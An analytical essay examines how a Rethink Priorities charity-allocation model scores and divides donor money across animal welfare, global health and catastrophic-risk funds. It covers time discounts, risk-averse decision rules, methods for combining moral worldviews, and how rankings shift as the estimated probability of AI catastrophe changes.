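In the current model, each worldview has a wash-out factor and a cluelessness factor for each of six periods: 0 to 4 years from now, 5 to 9, 10 to 19, 20 to 99, 100 to 499, and 500 or more. A factor of 1 counts the period in full, and 0 leaves it out. The launch version had a single time discount for each period. Duffy acknowledged that this mixed up cluelessness with the moral view that people who may never be born don't count.

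These settings hardly matter for GiveWell, since about 90% of the life-years it saves in the published data fall in the first five years. For the catastrophic-risk funds, the weight on the last period matters mainly in whether it is zero. The effects in that period are so large that any other weight a donor is likely to enter leaves Sentinel Bio far ahead of GiveWell under the neutral profile. A donor who expects 99.9% of the effect to disappear, and enters 0.001, gets the same ranking as one who expects all of it to last.

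Duffy confirmed in the launch discussion that the results are sensitive to any weight on the far future meaningfully above zero, and said that the range of worldviews limits this problem. Five of the 14 worldviews at launch, which together held 30% of the credence, gave no weight to effects more than 100 years away. How that 30% affects the allocation of money depends on the method of combining worldviews. She also pointed out that weight on the far future can count against AI work. A highly risk-averse donor who gives the last period a weight of only 1% might avoid some catastrophic-risk funds, because a grant that accidentally raised the risk of extinction would do permanent harm.

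Duffy would like to replace the single factor for 500 years and beyond, since a prediction 501 years ahead deserves more trust than one a million years ahead. One candidate is a discount that grows with the time horizon, based on how quickly forecasts lose accuracy. That would be better than an abrupt change at 500 years, though nobody has data on forecasts over such long periods.

A 100-year cutoff is also poorly suited to extinction. Most effects fade over time, but extinction is permanent, so wash-out is a weaker objection here than it is for a law or a school. The more serious doubt is whether a given AI grant raises or lowers the risk. That doubt applies from the first year, so ignoring everything after a century reduces the stakes without resolving it. The cutoff makes more sense for donors who are unsure whether the distant future would be worth having.

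### Whether to depart from expected value

The main objection to maximising expected value is that it leads to fanaticism, the willingness to give up any certain good for a tiny enough chance of a large enough prize. Duffy asks whether someone who would choose a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people over saving 10 almost certainly would also choose a one in a hundred billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion. Both gambles save 12 people on average. The opening post of Rethink Priorities' 2023 series describes a stranger who claims magical powers and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow in exchange for your wallet today. If the promised reward is big enough, a strict maximiser has to hand over the wallet.

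AI risk differs from the stranger's offer because many informed people put the probability of catastrophe at 5% or 10%, and only the chance that one donor's money makes the difference is tiny. A single vote in a national election also has a tiny chance of deciding the outcome, yet few people call voting fanatical. The charge of fanaticism applies more clearly to the value term. Under the neutral profile, AI work is 10²⁵ times as cost-effective as bed nets only because of futures in which humanity fills many galaxies. A donor can disregard those futures and still think the AI programme is worth funding for its benefits to the next few generations.

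Philosophers have formal arguments that maximising expected value is the only rational policy. A reader of the forum version of Duffy's report for Rethink Priorities argued more simply that risk aversion made little sense outside money. Economists derive risk aversion from the falling value of extra consumption, since a second million dollars does less for someone than the first. The reader's point was that this doesn't apply to saving lives, because the thousandth person saved matters as much as the first.

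When many donors are each cautious about the difference they personally make, they can also save fewer people as a group. Suppose 10,000 donors each choose between the malaria project and a disaster project, and the disasters are independent. If they all choose malaria, they save 100,000 people. If they all choose disaster projects, they save 120,000 on average, and more than 100,000 about 95% of the time. It makes no difference to the people at risk whose donation saves them, which counts against the donors' caution. This argument is weaker for extinction, because the donors' gambles all depend on the same civilisation and there is no long run over which the successes average out.

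Any rule that ignores small probabilities needs a cutoff, and the choice is arbitrary. Rethink Priorities says that its choice of the 97.5th percentile is a judgment call and that a different threshold would have produced different results. Near the cutoff, a small difference in probability can change a project's score substantially. If projects cannot backfire and all successes are equally valuable, a project with a 2% chance of success keeps 3.5% of its expected value under the upside-skeptical profile, and one with a 3% chance keeps 28%. Because the second project also has a higher expected value to begin with, its score is about twelve times as high.

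The result also depends on how donors group their giving. A grant with a 1% chance of success keeps about 0.3% of its value under the profile. Fifty such independent grants, scored as one fund, keep about 90%, because the fund has a 40% chance of at least one success. Even a donation to bed nets loses most of its value under the profile if it is small enough. If a net costs $5 and saving a life costs $4,000, a person who buys one net has a 1 in 800 chance of saving anybody. People don't treat this as a reason not to buy nets, because the charity buys millions of them. Cautious donors can apply the same reasoning within a cause. Buchak's *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that dislike of risk or of unknown odds can be a good reason to divide money among several charities instead of giving it all to the most promising.

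Pooling helps much less with extinction risk, which is why critics say such caution ignores the greatest stakes. If a programme is certain to lower the chance of extinction by 0.5 percentage points, but the simulations record only whether it prevented a catastrophe, its successes lie above the 99.5th percentile, and the upside-skeptical profile reduces its value to about a thousandth. A society that used this method would hardly ever pay to prevent an unlikely disaster, however bad. Scoring the reduction in risk itself, as Duffy did for unknown odds, avoids this result and still penalises projects whose effect on the risk is doubtful.

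The leaders of Rethink Priorities concluded that no argument for any one of these theories is decisive. They still calculate expected value, which they think in most cases gives the same results as a version that rounds the smallest probabilities down to zero. They also apply risk-averse rules and look for options that do well under all of them. This is sensible for an organisation that has to act, but it tends to favour projects like hen campaigns, which don't score very badly under any rule. AI work no longer does well under every rule once one of them counts only catastrophes actually prevented, so the choice of rules matters as much here as the choice of a cutoff for small probabilities.

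## Combining worldviews into one allocation

A donor who finds plain expected value about as convincing as a more cautious rule still has to choose one allocation. The donor could follow whichever view seems more likely, split the money in proportion to how likely each view seems, or look for a compromise. Rethink Priorities' tools include rules of all three kinds, and the rules can produce nearly opposite allocations from the same inputs.

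### The Portfolio Builder

A donor with settled values may still want to fund several causes, because each does less good per dollar as it receives more money. The Portfolio Builder, which Rethink Priorities lists among the foundations of its fund, is for such donors. They specify how fast returns fall in each cause and how much risk is acceptable.

The best split between causes depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose a hypothetical donor divides $10 million between AI safety and bed nets, and at equal funding a dollar to AI safety does four times as much good as a dollar to bed nets. The split is best when the next dollar would do equal good in either cause. The table gives AI safety's share for three rates of diminishing returns, and again for a donor who thinks AI safety does eight times as much good, as someone might after doubling their probability of an AI catastrophe.

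| Fall in the good done by the next dollar when a cause's funding doubles | AI safety's share if it is 4 times as good | AI safety's share if it is 8 times as good |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 94% | 98% |
| 50% | 80% | 89% |
| 75% | 67% | 74% |

Doubling the probability shifts at most nine percentage points of the budget. Going from the slowest decline in returns to the fastest shifts 27 points, and donors usually know even less about that decline than about the probability. A dislike of long shots can matter more than either. If it makes AI safety look half as good as bed nets instead of four times as good, AI safety's share in the middle row drops from 80% to 33%.

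A probability of AI catastrophe can affect the tool's split only by changing how much good the donor expects from money spent on catastrophic risks. It is not one of the tool's two main inputs.

### Delegates and projects

Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool is for donors who are unsure of their values. It describes each worldview with scores from 0 to 1 under five headings: which creatures matter, whether people who do not yet exist matter, whether preventing bad things counts for more than creating good ones, what makes an outcome good (such as pleasure, flourishing or justice), and how much risk to take. The tool's Kantian, who thinks morality consists of universal rules that protect rational beings, scores humans at 1 and animals at 0, cares about justice but not pleasure, and strongly dislikes risk.

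Each project has a matching description, which gives the share of its benefits under each heading, and a scale, which is the amount of good it would do if it succeeded and the donor valued all its benefits fully. The tool combines the two descriptions into a score. In a simplified version, a project that sends 20% of its benefits to people alive now and 80% to future people would get 28% of its scale under a worldview that gives present people full weight and future people a tenth of that. It would get its full scale under a worldview that counts everyone equally.

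The Cassandra Fund, one of the tool's hypothetical projects, tries to get safety laws passed by making the public more aware of existential threats. To set its scale, the modellers had to guess how long and how good the future would be, and decide whether a group that helps avert a catastrophe deserves credit for all or only part of the future it saved. By default, the fund's scale is more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project and more than ten times that of a shrimp project. Even so, no worldview ranks it first, and it does poorly under all three decision rules that Rethink Priorities tried with every worldview equally represented. If its scale is ten times larger, two of those rules favour it.

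The tool has no separate setting for the probability of an AI catastrophe, so users have to multiply that probability by the share of the risk a project removes and enter the result as the project's chance of success. If the probability is 10% and the project removes a thousandth of the risk, its chance of averting a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. The result is the same if the probability is 1% and the project removes a hundredth of the risk, so two donors whose estimates of the probability differ tenfold can enter identical settings without noticing.

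It is also easy to set the figures too high. Rethink Priorities reports that if the Cassandra Fund has no downsides and a 10% chance of success, about half the worldviews rank it first even at a fairly modest scale. If success means averting an existential catastrophe, a 10% chance is a risk reduction of 1,000 basis points from a single project, whereas Duffy called a reduction of 50 basis points for $1 billion implausible.

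### The same parliament under six rules

Rethink Priorities used the tool to ask what effective altruists as a group would fund. In a 2019 survey of the movement, about 67% identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other views that judge acts by their results, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties. The modellers gave two thirds of the seats to various utilitarians. A quarter of these were negative utilitarians, who count only the reduction of suffering. They also gave many seats to egalitarians, to represent members who care most about animals. This was the modellers' own judgement, since the survey did not ask which views animal advocates hold.

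The delegates chose among nine projects, three from each cause area. One of the catastrophic-risk projects concerned AI.

| Rule | How it decides | What it funded |
|---|---|---|
| My favourite theory | Follow the worldview with the highest credence | Mainly catastrophic-risk projects |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Average the scores, weighted by credence | Shrimp and AI |
| Ranked choice voting | Delegates rank the projects and one project wins all the money | Shrimp |
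| Approval voting | Choose the allocation that most delegates find acceptable | All three causes, with little for standard health projects |
| Moral marketplace | Give each worldview a share of the budget to spend as it prefers | The widest spread |
| Nash bargaining | As in the marketplace, but with room for deals | Nearly the same as the marketplace |

Every row uses the same values, probabilities and facts about the projects. Rethink Priorities concluded that the rule for combining worldviews matters a lot, and that a donor who is unsure which moral view is right will also be unsure which rule to use.

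### Eight million dollars to GiveWell, or none

Rethink Priorities uses the smaller case of a donor with $10 million and two worldviews to show where such differences come from. Both worldviews count only humans and discount the future in the same way. The donor gives 20% credence to the risk-neutral worldview and 80% to the upside-sceptical one, which gives less weight to the most optimistic results.

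Credence-weighted sharing assigns each worldview a share of the money equal to its credence, and the model spends that share on the fund that scores highest under that worldview. GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio, the biosecurity fund, gets $2 million. The size of the scores does not affect the split as long as the top fund under each worldview stays the same.

Under maximising expected choiceworthiness, the model multiplies each worldview's score for a fund by the worldview's credence, adds the results and gives the money to the fund with the highest total. Sentinel Bio scores about 10³¹ under the risk-neutral worldview, and GiveWell scores about 20,000 under both worldviews. The risk-neutral worldview has a credence of one fifth, and a fifth of 10³¹ is far more than 20,000, so Sentinel Bio gets all $10 million.

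Rethink Priorities explains the result by saying that the sceptical scores, at around 10⁴, are too small to make a practical difference. That is true of GiveWell's score, but the sceptical worldview also gives Sentinel Bio a score of about −5 × 10²⁹. At 80% credence in the sceptical worldview, this offsets about a fifth of the risk-neutral worldview's contribution. If that credence rose above about 95.6%, Sentinel Bio's total would turn negative and GiveWell would get the whole budget. Either worldview can therefore determine the entire allocation if its credence-weighted scores are large enough.

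At 80/20, the AI fund's total is about −2 × 10³¹, the worst of any fund, because its sceptical score is so far below zero. The total would be positive only if credence in the risk-neutral worldview exceeded 96%. On these scores, maximising expected choiceworthiness favours biosecurity and rejects AI work, although people often assume it favours AI work because the stakes are so large.

Adding up scores from different worldviews also requires a common unit. The two worldviews here share their moral weights, so the sum makes sense. When moral weights differ, there is no natural exchange rate between the scores, so the 2026 model's switch of base unit to a year lived with disability can alter the totals on its own. Suppose averting a year of disability is worth 0.8 of a life-year under one worldview and 0.5 under another. If the disability year is now set to 1 under both, every score under the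 first worldview rises by 25% and every score under the second doubles. The second worldview gains influence over the sum even though the values in both are unchanged. Unless the modellers rescale the scores, changing the base unit can change the allocation under this rule, but not under credence-weighted sharing.

Credence-weighted sharing is awkward too, because it ignores how strongly one worldview objects to what another funds. By the sceptical worldview's scores, the $2 million that goes to Sentinel Bio does more than 10²⁴ times as much harm as the $8 million that goes to GiveWell does good.

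### Bargaining and approval

Nash bargaining treats the worldviews as parties to a negotiation. For each possible allocation, it calculates how much each worldview gains compared with having no deal and raises that gain to the power of the credence in that worldview. It then multiplies the results and picks the allocation with the largest product.

Suppose two worldviews with 80% and 20% credence each see value in only one fund, and see no harm in the other. If x is the number of millions that the first fund gets out of ten, the product is

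> x^0.8 × (10 − x)^0.2

The product is largest when x is 8, the same split as under credence-weighted sharing. Multiplying all of one worldview's scores by 10²⁵ multiplies every product by the same factor, so the best split does not change. Enormous far-future numbers therefore cannot dominate a Nash bargain. The size of a single project still matters because it affects which projects a worldview prefers, which is how a tenfold increase in scale helped the Cassandra Fund under this rule.

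Nash bargaining differs from proportional sharing when a compromise exists. Suppose two worldviews have equal credence and $10 million between them. One values only AI safety, the other only bed nets, and each gets 10 units of good per $1 million spent on its favourite. If they split the money, each gets 50 units. If a pandemic project gives both worldviews 7 units per $1 million, spending all the money there gives each 70 units. Nash bargaining funds the pandemic project, though neither worldview ranks it first, because the product of their gains is larger (70 × 70 rather than 50 × 50).

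In the 80/20 case there is no such bargain between GiveWell and Sentinel Bio, because moving a dollar from one to the other always makes one of the worldviews worse off. The result therefore depends on what happens if the worldviews fail to agree. If each would spend its own share, the split stays at $8 million and $2 million. If neither would spend anything, the sceptical worldview would veto the grant to Sentinel Bio, because it considers that grant harmful and prefers no grant.

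In approval voting, each delegate votes yes or no on each allocation, which tends to favour mixtures that many delegates find acceptable. It still didn't favour the Cassandra Fund when the fund's scale increased tenfold, because a larger scale makes supporters more enthusiastic without persuading delegates who discount the future. With only two worldviews, there is little room for compromise. If sceptical delegates reject any allocation that includes a fund they think harmful, the 80% would vote through an allocation to GiveWell alone.

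### How the 2026 model divides $200 million

The 2026 model starts by scoring every fund under every worldview. For each kind of effect, the launch version calculated

> score = moral weight × sum over the six periods of (effect in the period × weight on the period)

In Rethink Priorities' example, GiveWell scores about 20,000. Lives saved contribute about 12,900 of that, and effects on disability and income contribute the rest.

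The model then hands out the money:

1. It takes the first $2 million and allocates it by one aggregation method. Under credence-weighted sharing, a worldview with 5% credence directs $100,000 of each step.
2. It lowers the score of each fund that received money, according to that fund's curve of diminishing returns.
3. It repeats this with the next $2 million until the $200 million has gone, which takes 100 steps.
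4. It starts again from an empty budget with the next aggregation method.
5. It averages the allocations, weighted by a credence in each method.

The worked examples allocate money in steps of $10 million. With $100 million and only the risk-neutral worldview, the first step goes to Sentinel Bio, whose score is about 1% higher than that of Longview's nuclear fund. That $10 million lowers Sentinel Bio's score below the nuclear fund's, and the remaining steps mostly alternate between the two. The final split is $60 million for biosecurity and $40 million for nuclear work. The AI fund starts at about a tenth of their scores, so it would get nothing until both scores had fallen by roughly nine tenths.

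When the upside-sceptical worldview has 30% credence, GiveWell gets $30 million of the $100 million, Sentinel Bio $40 million and the nuclear fund $30 million. A last example includes animals, with 45% credence in a risk-neutral worldview concerned only with humans, 40% in an animal welfare worldview and 15% in a sceptical worldview that favours GiveWell. The animal funds get $40 million, half of it for the cage-free fund. Sentinel Bio gets $27 million, the nuclear fund $18 million and GiveWell $15 million.

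The cause areas therefore get 45%, 40% and 15%, the same shares as the credences. Rethink Priorities fairly presents this as a diversified portfolio that follows from moral uncertainty, but anyone could have worked out the split between causes without running the model. Under credence-weighted sharing, the cost-effectiveness estimates affect that split only when they change which cause a worldview prefers. The AI fund gets nothing in any of the published examples.

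The model spreads money across funds because it combines worldviews and because returns fall as a fund receives more. Rethink Priorities gives a different explanation to readers who ask why AI doesn't get the whole fund, saying that even a small amount of risk aversion, or doubt about the far future, makes a more diversified portfolio rational. But in the $10 million example, all the money goes to GiveWell under the cautious worldview and to Sentinel Bio under the risk-neutral one. Buchak argues that cautious donors should spread their donations across funds whose failures are unrelated, but the model scores one fund at a time, so it doesn't count this benefit.

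The way the modellers group projects into funds probably also affects the allocation. The model lowers a fund's score as that fund receives money. It represents animal welfare as three funds, each with its own diminishing-returns curve, and AI safety as one. If the modellers added a second AI fund, such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which Rethink Priorities intends to assess, its score would start out not yet lowered by spending. If the two funds would back many of the same groups, the model would then overstate how much money the field can absorb, unless the modellers redrew both curves.

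### The launch split

Rethink Priorities set the launch allocation on 18 May 2026, using 14 worldviews and nine aggregation methods. One reader of the announcement objected to the 46% share for animal welfare, and another objected that this was 2.5 times the share for human welfare. By these figures, global health received about 18%, which leaves about 36% for the three catastrophic-risk funds.

| Cause area | Share at launch | Amount out of $200 million |
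|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare (three funds) | 46% | $92 million |
| Global catastrophic risk (three funds) | about 36% | about $72 million |
| Global health and development (two funds) | about 18% | about $36 million |

According to Nick Laing, the EA Animal Welfare Fund's share was 13%, or $26 million, so the two funds run by the Navigation Fund shared about 33%. The reader who mentioned the 2.5 ratio also thought a third of the money was going to AI risk, but that figure matches the combined share of all three catastrophic-risk funds, so AI's share alone must have been smaller.

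The reader complained that these proportions felt wrong and that modelling something as uncertain as AI risk was treacherous. That intuition is weak evidence about which fund does more good, but better evidence about the reader's moral weights. Those weights are among the model's inputs, so it makes sense to enter them in the Donor Compass and see what changes.

Another reader objected to how the launch inputs divided credence among worldviews. They gave 60% to consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, and this reader's own figure was far lower. The reader preferred the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of basic duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, which was not among the 14 worldviews. Duffy replied that people can enter their own combination in the advanced mode, and hoped that Ross's theory would fit. It may fit badly. The later Rethink Priorities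 methodology still omits virtue ethics, and in it Rethink Priorities concedes that its versions of non-consequentialist theories are only proxies for what those theories would recommend, because the model needs one number for each option and such theories often don't supply one.

The launch percentages are out of date. Rethink Priorities has since revised several inputs and cut the aggregation methods from nine to six. It says the choice of method affects the results, so the cut could have changed the allocation even if every worldview had stayed the same. The current split is on the fund's homepage.

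### Is averaging the methods principled?

In arguing for more uncertainty about causes, Rethink Priorities bases its case for averaging on the weak evidence for any one aggregation method. Effective altruists tend to distrust a single randomised trial, and the philosophical arguments for an aggregation method are usually weaker evidence than that. A donor who strictly follows one method is therefore making a large bet on very little evidence.

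Averaging also limits the damage a bad method can do. In the 80/20 example, giving half the credence to credence-weighted sharing and half to maximising expected choiceworthiness allocates $4 million to GiveWell and $6 million to Sentinel Bio. If maximising expected choiceworthiness has only 10% credence, it can redirect at most 10% of the budget, however large the values it calculates. Rethink Priorities recommends giving no method more than half the credence and says it favours bargaining methods because they stop one extreme view from taking over the budget.

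The idea of proportional shares has some support in philosophy. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) start from the intuition that a donor should divide money among causes in proportion to the donor's credence in the theories that recommend them. They observe that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, although no existing account of moral uncertainty supported it, and they develop a bargaining approach that does. Lloyd also wrote a report on aggregation for Rethink Priorities.

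That work defends proportional shares for moral theories. Averaging over methods needs a further argument, because it applies credence-weighted sharing to the methods themselves. Someone who doubts that credence-weighted sharing is the right way to settle disagreements between worldviews has the same reasons to doubt it for disagreements between methods. One could assign credences to several ways of combining the methods, but those would then need combining too. Rethink Priorities has to stop somewhere, but its published material doesn't show that this is the right place.

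Averaging can also produce an allocation that no method recommends, such as the split of $4 million and $6 million in the example. This is less of a problem for money than for most decisions, since a fund can make two partial grants and both will usually do some good. It is more serious when a grant is harmful under one worldview, because the averaged allocation then funds some of the harm along with the benefit.

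The weights on the methods are the most arbitrary part. Davis told Laing that he chose the aggregation methods himself. He offered this as reassurance, since his background covers several causes, but it means that one person's judgement settled an input that can affect the allocation more than most of the research on individual funds. The average also depends on which methods are listed. If three of nine equally weighted methods resemble bargaining, bargaining determines a third of the budget. If the modellers drop three of the others and keep the weights equal, its share rises to half. The Moral Parliament results show that some methods behave almost identically, so giving every listed method equal weight is a poor choice.

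Few users are equipped to choose better ones. One reader of the launch announcement tried the Donor Compass's advanced mode and found unexplained technical terms such as "Lexicographic Maximin". This rule makes the least satisfied worldview as well off as possible, then the next least satisfied, and so on. The quiz also gave the reader a result without showing which answers had produced it.

Averaging is reasonable as insurance against choosing a very bad method. Donors with no strong view about methods have little reason to object to it, but donors who are convinced that one method is right have no reason to accept it. Publishing the six allocations next to the average would help both kinds of donor see how much of each fund's share depends on the worldviews and how much on the weights that someone at Rethink Priorities gave to the methods.

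## How far rankings move when AI risk inputs change

Donors who have settled on their worldviews and how to combine them may still be unsure about the underlying forecast of AI catastrophe. They can test how much the forecast matters by changing only that input and checking whether a different fund ranks first.

Rethink Priorities' published fund scores can be used to test how far rankings move when the probability of AI catastrophe changes, even without knowing the probability behind the scores. This requires assuming that the AI fund's score is proportional to that probability, so that doubling the risk doubles the score. The assumption follows from calculating the score as probability times fraction of risk removed times value saved. It is a good approximation for small changes at low probabilities, but can be badly wrong elsewhere.

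### When the far future counts

For the risk-neutral donor in the worked example, who gives some weight to the far future, the AI fund scores 1.10 × 10³⁰ and GiveWell about 20,000. GiveWell would overtake the AI fund only if the probability of AI extinction were about 5 × 10²⁵ times lower. If the modellers used 10%, it would have to fall to about 2 in 10²⁷. The lowest estimate in Aird's database, 0.05%, is only 200 times lower than 10%. No published forecast comes close to reversing this ranking, so a donor who disputes it has to question the value of the future or whether AI grants do any good.

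The choice between AI and biosecurity is much closer, because Sentinel Bio's score is only about ten times the AI fund's. If the AI fund's score rises in proportion to the probability of AI catastrophe, a tenfold increase in that probability would make the two scores about equal. A donor who starts at 10% could never raise it that far, since it would have to exceed 100%.

But strict proportion is the wrong rule at high probabilities. Suppose p is the chance that AI causes extinction, b is the chance that a pandemic does, and the two are independent. The same money removes a fraction f of the first risk or g of the second. Humanity has to survive both, so

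> value of AI work ÷ value of pandemic work = [f × p × (1 − b)] ÷ [g × b × (1 − p)]

The ratio is proportional to the odds of an AI catastrophe, p ÷ (1 − p), rather than its probability, p. As AI extinction becomes likelier, preventing a pandemic is worth less, because AI may kill the survivors anyway. A donor who starts with a probability of 10% would rank the two funds equal if that estimate rose to about 53%. For a donor who starts at 5%, the funds would be equal at about 35%.

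The threshold is different again if the donor keeps the total extinction risk fixed and changes only how it is divided among threats, so that any increase in AI's share lowers the others'. In the tournament experts' figures, AI accounts for 66% of the risk from the three threats. Raising that share to 80%, and shrinking the other two proportionally, doubles the AI fund's score relative to Sentinel Bio's. Raising it to about 95% multiplies the relative score by ten. This is why Rethink Priorities can warn that small changes in the shares shift significant parts of the allocation, even though the AI fund looks so far behind.

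The tenfold figure also assumes that a fund's harms grow in proportion to its benefits. In the published scores, modelled harms appear to cancel about 96% of the AI fund's benefits. If a bad grant raises the existing risk by some percentage, harms and benefits grow together and the tenfold figure holds. If it adds a fixed number of basis points, for example by hurrying a company into releasing a system a year early, only the benefits grow with the probability. A 37% rise in the AI input would then be enough for the AI fund to overtake Sentinel Bio, and a 4% fall would make the AI fund's score negative. The backfire estimate behind these numbers is very rough, so the increase in AI risk needed to change the ranking could be anywhere from about a third to tenfold.

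### When only the next few generations count

Duffy found that an existential risk project has to remove about 1.5 basis points of risk per $1 billion to be ten times as cost-effective as bed nets. Dividing that by a forecast of AI risk gives the share of the risk that $1 billion would have to remove. The table also shows the result for the 0.16 basis points needed to match bed nets and the 9.4 needed to match hen campaigns at Rethink Priorities' animal weights.

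| Probability of AI extinction | Share of the risk to remove, to be ten times as good as bed nets | To match bed nets | To match hen campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 25% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 3% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 0.15% | 0.016% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.3% |

Changing the probability of AI catastrophe can be enough to change the ranking. Suppose a donor believes that $1 billion removes 0.5% of whatever AI risk there is. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.38%, AI work is barely more cost-effective than bed nets. At 3% it is about ten times as cost-effective as bed nets, and at 10% about thirty times. It becomes more cost-effective than hen campaigns at about 19%, or at 1.2% if the donor uses Duffy's low animal weights. Informed people's estimates fall on both sides of nearly all these thresholds.

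The thresholds depend just as much on the assumption that $1 billion removes 0.5% of the risk. If $1 billion removes only 0.05%, AI work needs a catastrophe probability of about 3% to match the nets, and no probability is high enough for it to match hen campaigns at the higher weights. If $1 billion removes 5%, AI work beats the hen campaigns at any probability above 2%.

The forecast also affects the project's score only if the donor holds fixed the share of the risk that the project removes. Duffy's own scenarios instead specify the drop in basis points, so a donor who adopts one of them and then changes the probability of AI catastrophe gets the same score. That doesn't show that the probability is unimportant, because the drop of 1.5 basis points already includes it.

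### When the donor distrusts the best outcomes

Under the upside-sceptical profile, which discounts the most optimistic results, the AI fund scores −2.71 × 10³¹ and GiveWell about 19,800. Doubling the AI input doubles the AI fund's score to −5.42 × 10³¹, and cutting the input to a thousandth changes the score to −2.71 × 10²⁸. Setting the input to zero raises the score only to zero, so no probability of AI catastrophe would lead a donor with this profile to give to the AI fund.

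If proportion holds, the donor's view of AI safety work also changes perversely, getting worse as they come to think AI is more dangerous. Larger stakes multiply both the harm from a backfire and the benefit of a success, but the profile counts all of the harm and leaves out most of the benefit.

This result depends on how the probability enters the simulation. If the modellers multiply each simulated outcome by the probability of catastrophe, changing the probability rescales every outcome and the sign stays the same. The 2023 model instead draws at random whether a catastrophe was coming, so a higher probability makes successes more frequent. The profile is sensitive to that frequency because it discounts only the top 2.5% of outcomes.

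It can matter a lot whether a higher AI risk makes outcomes larger or more frequent. In the invented example used earlier for the 2023 model's large AI project, a success is worth 100 units and a backfire −30, and they make up 1.89% and 0.81% of simulations respectively. The upside-sceptical score is −0.20. If a higher AI risk doubled the size of every outcome, the score would be −0.40. If it doubled the frequency of successes and backfires, the score would be about +1.1, because a third of the successes would then lie below the cutoff and keep their full weight. The score turns positive when successes reach about 2.5% of simulations, which takes a rise in frequency of only a third.

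The AI fund's published scores were calculated after this step, so they cannot be used to tell which case applies to it. Its negative score is therefore good evidence that the modellers expect serious possible harms, but weak evidence that a more worried donor should avoid the fund.

### When several worldviews share the money

Under credence-weighted sharing, each worldview controls a share of the budget equal to the credence in it, which limits how much a change to the AI input can shift the allocation. In Rethink Priorities' last worked example, a risk-neutral worldview concerned only with people has 45% credence and so controls $45 million of a $100 million budget. Of that, $27 million goes to biosecurity, $18 million to nuclear work and none to AI. Lowering the AI input would therefore change none of these figures.

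Raising the input also changes nothing at first. As it rises to five times the published value, the AI fund's score goes from a tenth of the other two funds' scores to about half, and the AI fund receives money only if diminishing returns have cut their scores to its level. At ten times the published value, all three funds start with almost equal scores, and each gets about $15 million if their returns fall at similar rates. Another tenfold rise, if it were possible, would send most or all of the $45 million to AI. Catastrophic-risk funds would get 45% of the budget throughout, and the animal and health funds would lose no money.

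In this example the other 55% of the credence belongs to upside-sceptical worldviews. For worldviews that accept risk but ignore the distant future, by contrast, a forecast can move AI above bed nets or hens. All worldviews that ignore the distant future together accounted for 30% of the credence at launch. If none of them backed AI before the change and all of them did afterwards, the AI fund would gain 30% of the budget under this method. The real figure would be lower, since some of these worldviews may also be averse to long shots or give high weights to animals.

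The launch split suggests that those other commitments matter a great deal. The remaining 70% of the credence was in views that gave the far future some weight, yet the three catastrophic-risk funds together received only about 36% of the money. That figure averages nine aggregation methods, so it doesn't translate directly into votes. Still, much of the credence that could have gone to catastrophic risk evidently went elsewhere, and a higher probability of AI catastrophe would not by itself change that.

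Under maximising expected choiceworthiness, which adds up the scores across worldviews, the AI fund's total is already negative in the published 80/20 example, and a larger AI input makes it more negative. The result under Nash bargaining can change, because a larger input raises the AI fund relative to other funds. But averaging across methods limits how far a jump under any one of them moves the combined result.

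### The discount on every other cause

A high chance of AI catastrophe is also a reason to expect less from work on other causes. The launch version of the 2026 model therefore discounted the score of every fund outside AI. Rethink Priorities set the discount for each worldview equal to that worldview's probability of a near-term AI catastrophe. At launch, the probability was 40%, an informal estimate by Davis.

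In the discussion under Rethink Priorities' launch announcement, a reader, Chris Leong, doubted that 46% should go to ordinary animal welfare projects given the pace of AI, and asked what the discount covered. Davis replied that users could raise the discount, but that even setting it to 90% barely increased the money going to AI and reduced the total going to catastrophic risks.

This is surprising at first, because going from 40% to 90% cuts every other fund from 60% of its undiscounted score to 10%, a sixfold gain for the AI fund. The published scores help to explain it:

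- For the risk-neutral donor who counts the far future, the AI fund already beats GiveWell by a factor of 10²⁵, so another factor of six makes no difference there. Against Sentinel Bio, the AI fund goes from 16% of the score to 98%. A 90% discount stops just short of changing the order.
- For the upside-sceptical donor, GiveWell's score falls to about 2,000, and the AI fund's score is still far below zero.
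- For a donor who accepts risk but looks only a few generations ahead, the discount can matter. A project that removes 1.5 basis points per $1 billion yields about 180 healthy life-years per $1,000. A 40% discount cuts hen campaigns from 1,132 to 679, which keeps them ahead, while a 90% discount cuts them to 113.

Davis similarly argued that making everything else less effective does not make a long shot attractive under a cautious worldview. But at 90%, the AI fund should still receive some of a large budget under worldviews of the first kind, once Sentinel Bio and the nuclear fund have received their first grants. The small change suggests that these worldviews determine only a modest part of the allocation.

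The fall in the catastrophic-risk total is harder to explain. Davis thought it probably happened because the discount also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work. That can't be the whole explanation, because the discount applies equally to hens and bed nets, so it leaves the order of the seven non-AI funds unchanged within every worldview.

Rankings may move because a method adds up scores across worldviews with different discounts. Suppose two worldviews have equal credence. The first includes a risk of AI catastrophe and gives biosecurity 100 points before the discount for that risk. The second includes no such risk and gives hen campaigns 30 points. After weighting by credence, biosecurity leads by 30 to 15 with a 40% discount in the first worldview. With a 90% discount, it trails by 5 to 15, and funding moves to hen campaigns. Raising the first worldview's estimate of AI risk therefore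 reduces its influence on the ranking.

Reducing the value of other work by a single percentage was also crude, because it ignored when an AI catastrophe would happen. If a bed net saves a five-year-old who then lives to 65, it adds 60 years of life. A 40% chance of extinction ten years from now removes a third of that expected benefit, and the same chance thirty years from now removes a fifth. A hen welfare reform that does all its good within ten years would lose nothing in either case. Cutting both benefits by 40% would be justified only if the catastrophe came almost immediately.

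The discount and the AI fund's score were also separate inputs, although both depend on the chance of catastrophe. If a donor raises that chance from 10% to 50%, the AI fund's score should rise fivefold and the other funds' scores should fall from 90% to 50% of their undiscounted value, so the ratio between them should change ninefold. A user who raised only the discount saw the ratio change by a factor of just 1.8.

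### From a discount to a multiplier

Webster's report on the first distribution still describes the discount, so the first $700,000 was probably distributed using it. In the later version, Rethink Priorities replaced the discount with a multiplier for each fund and accounted for extinction separately.

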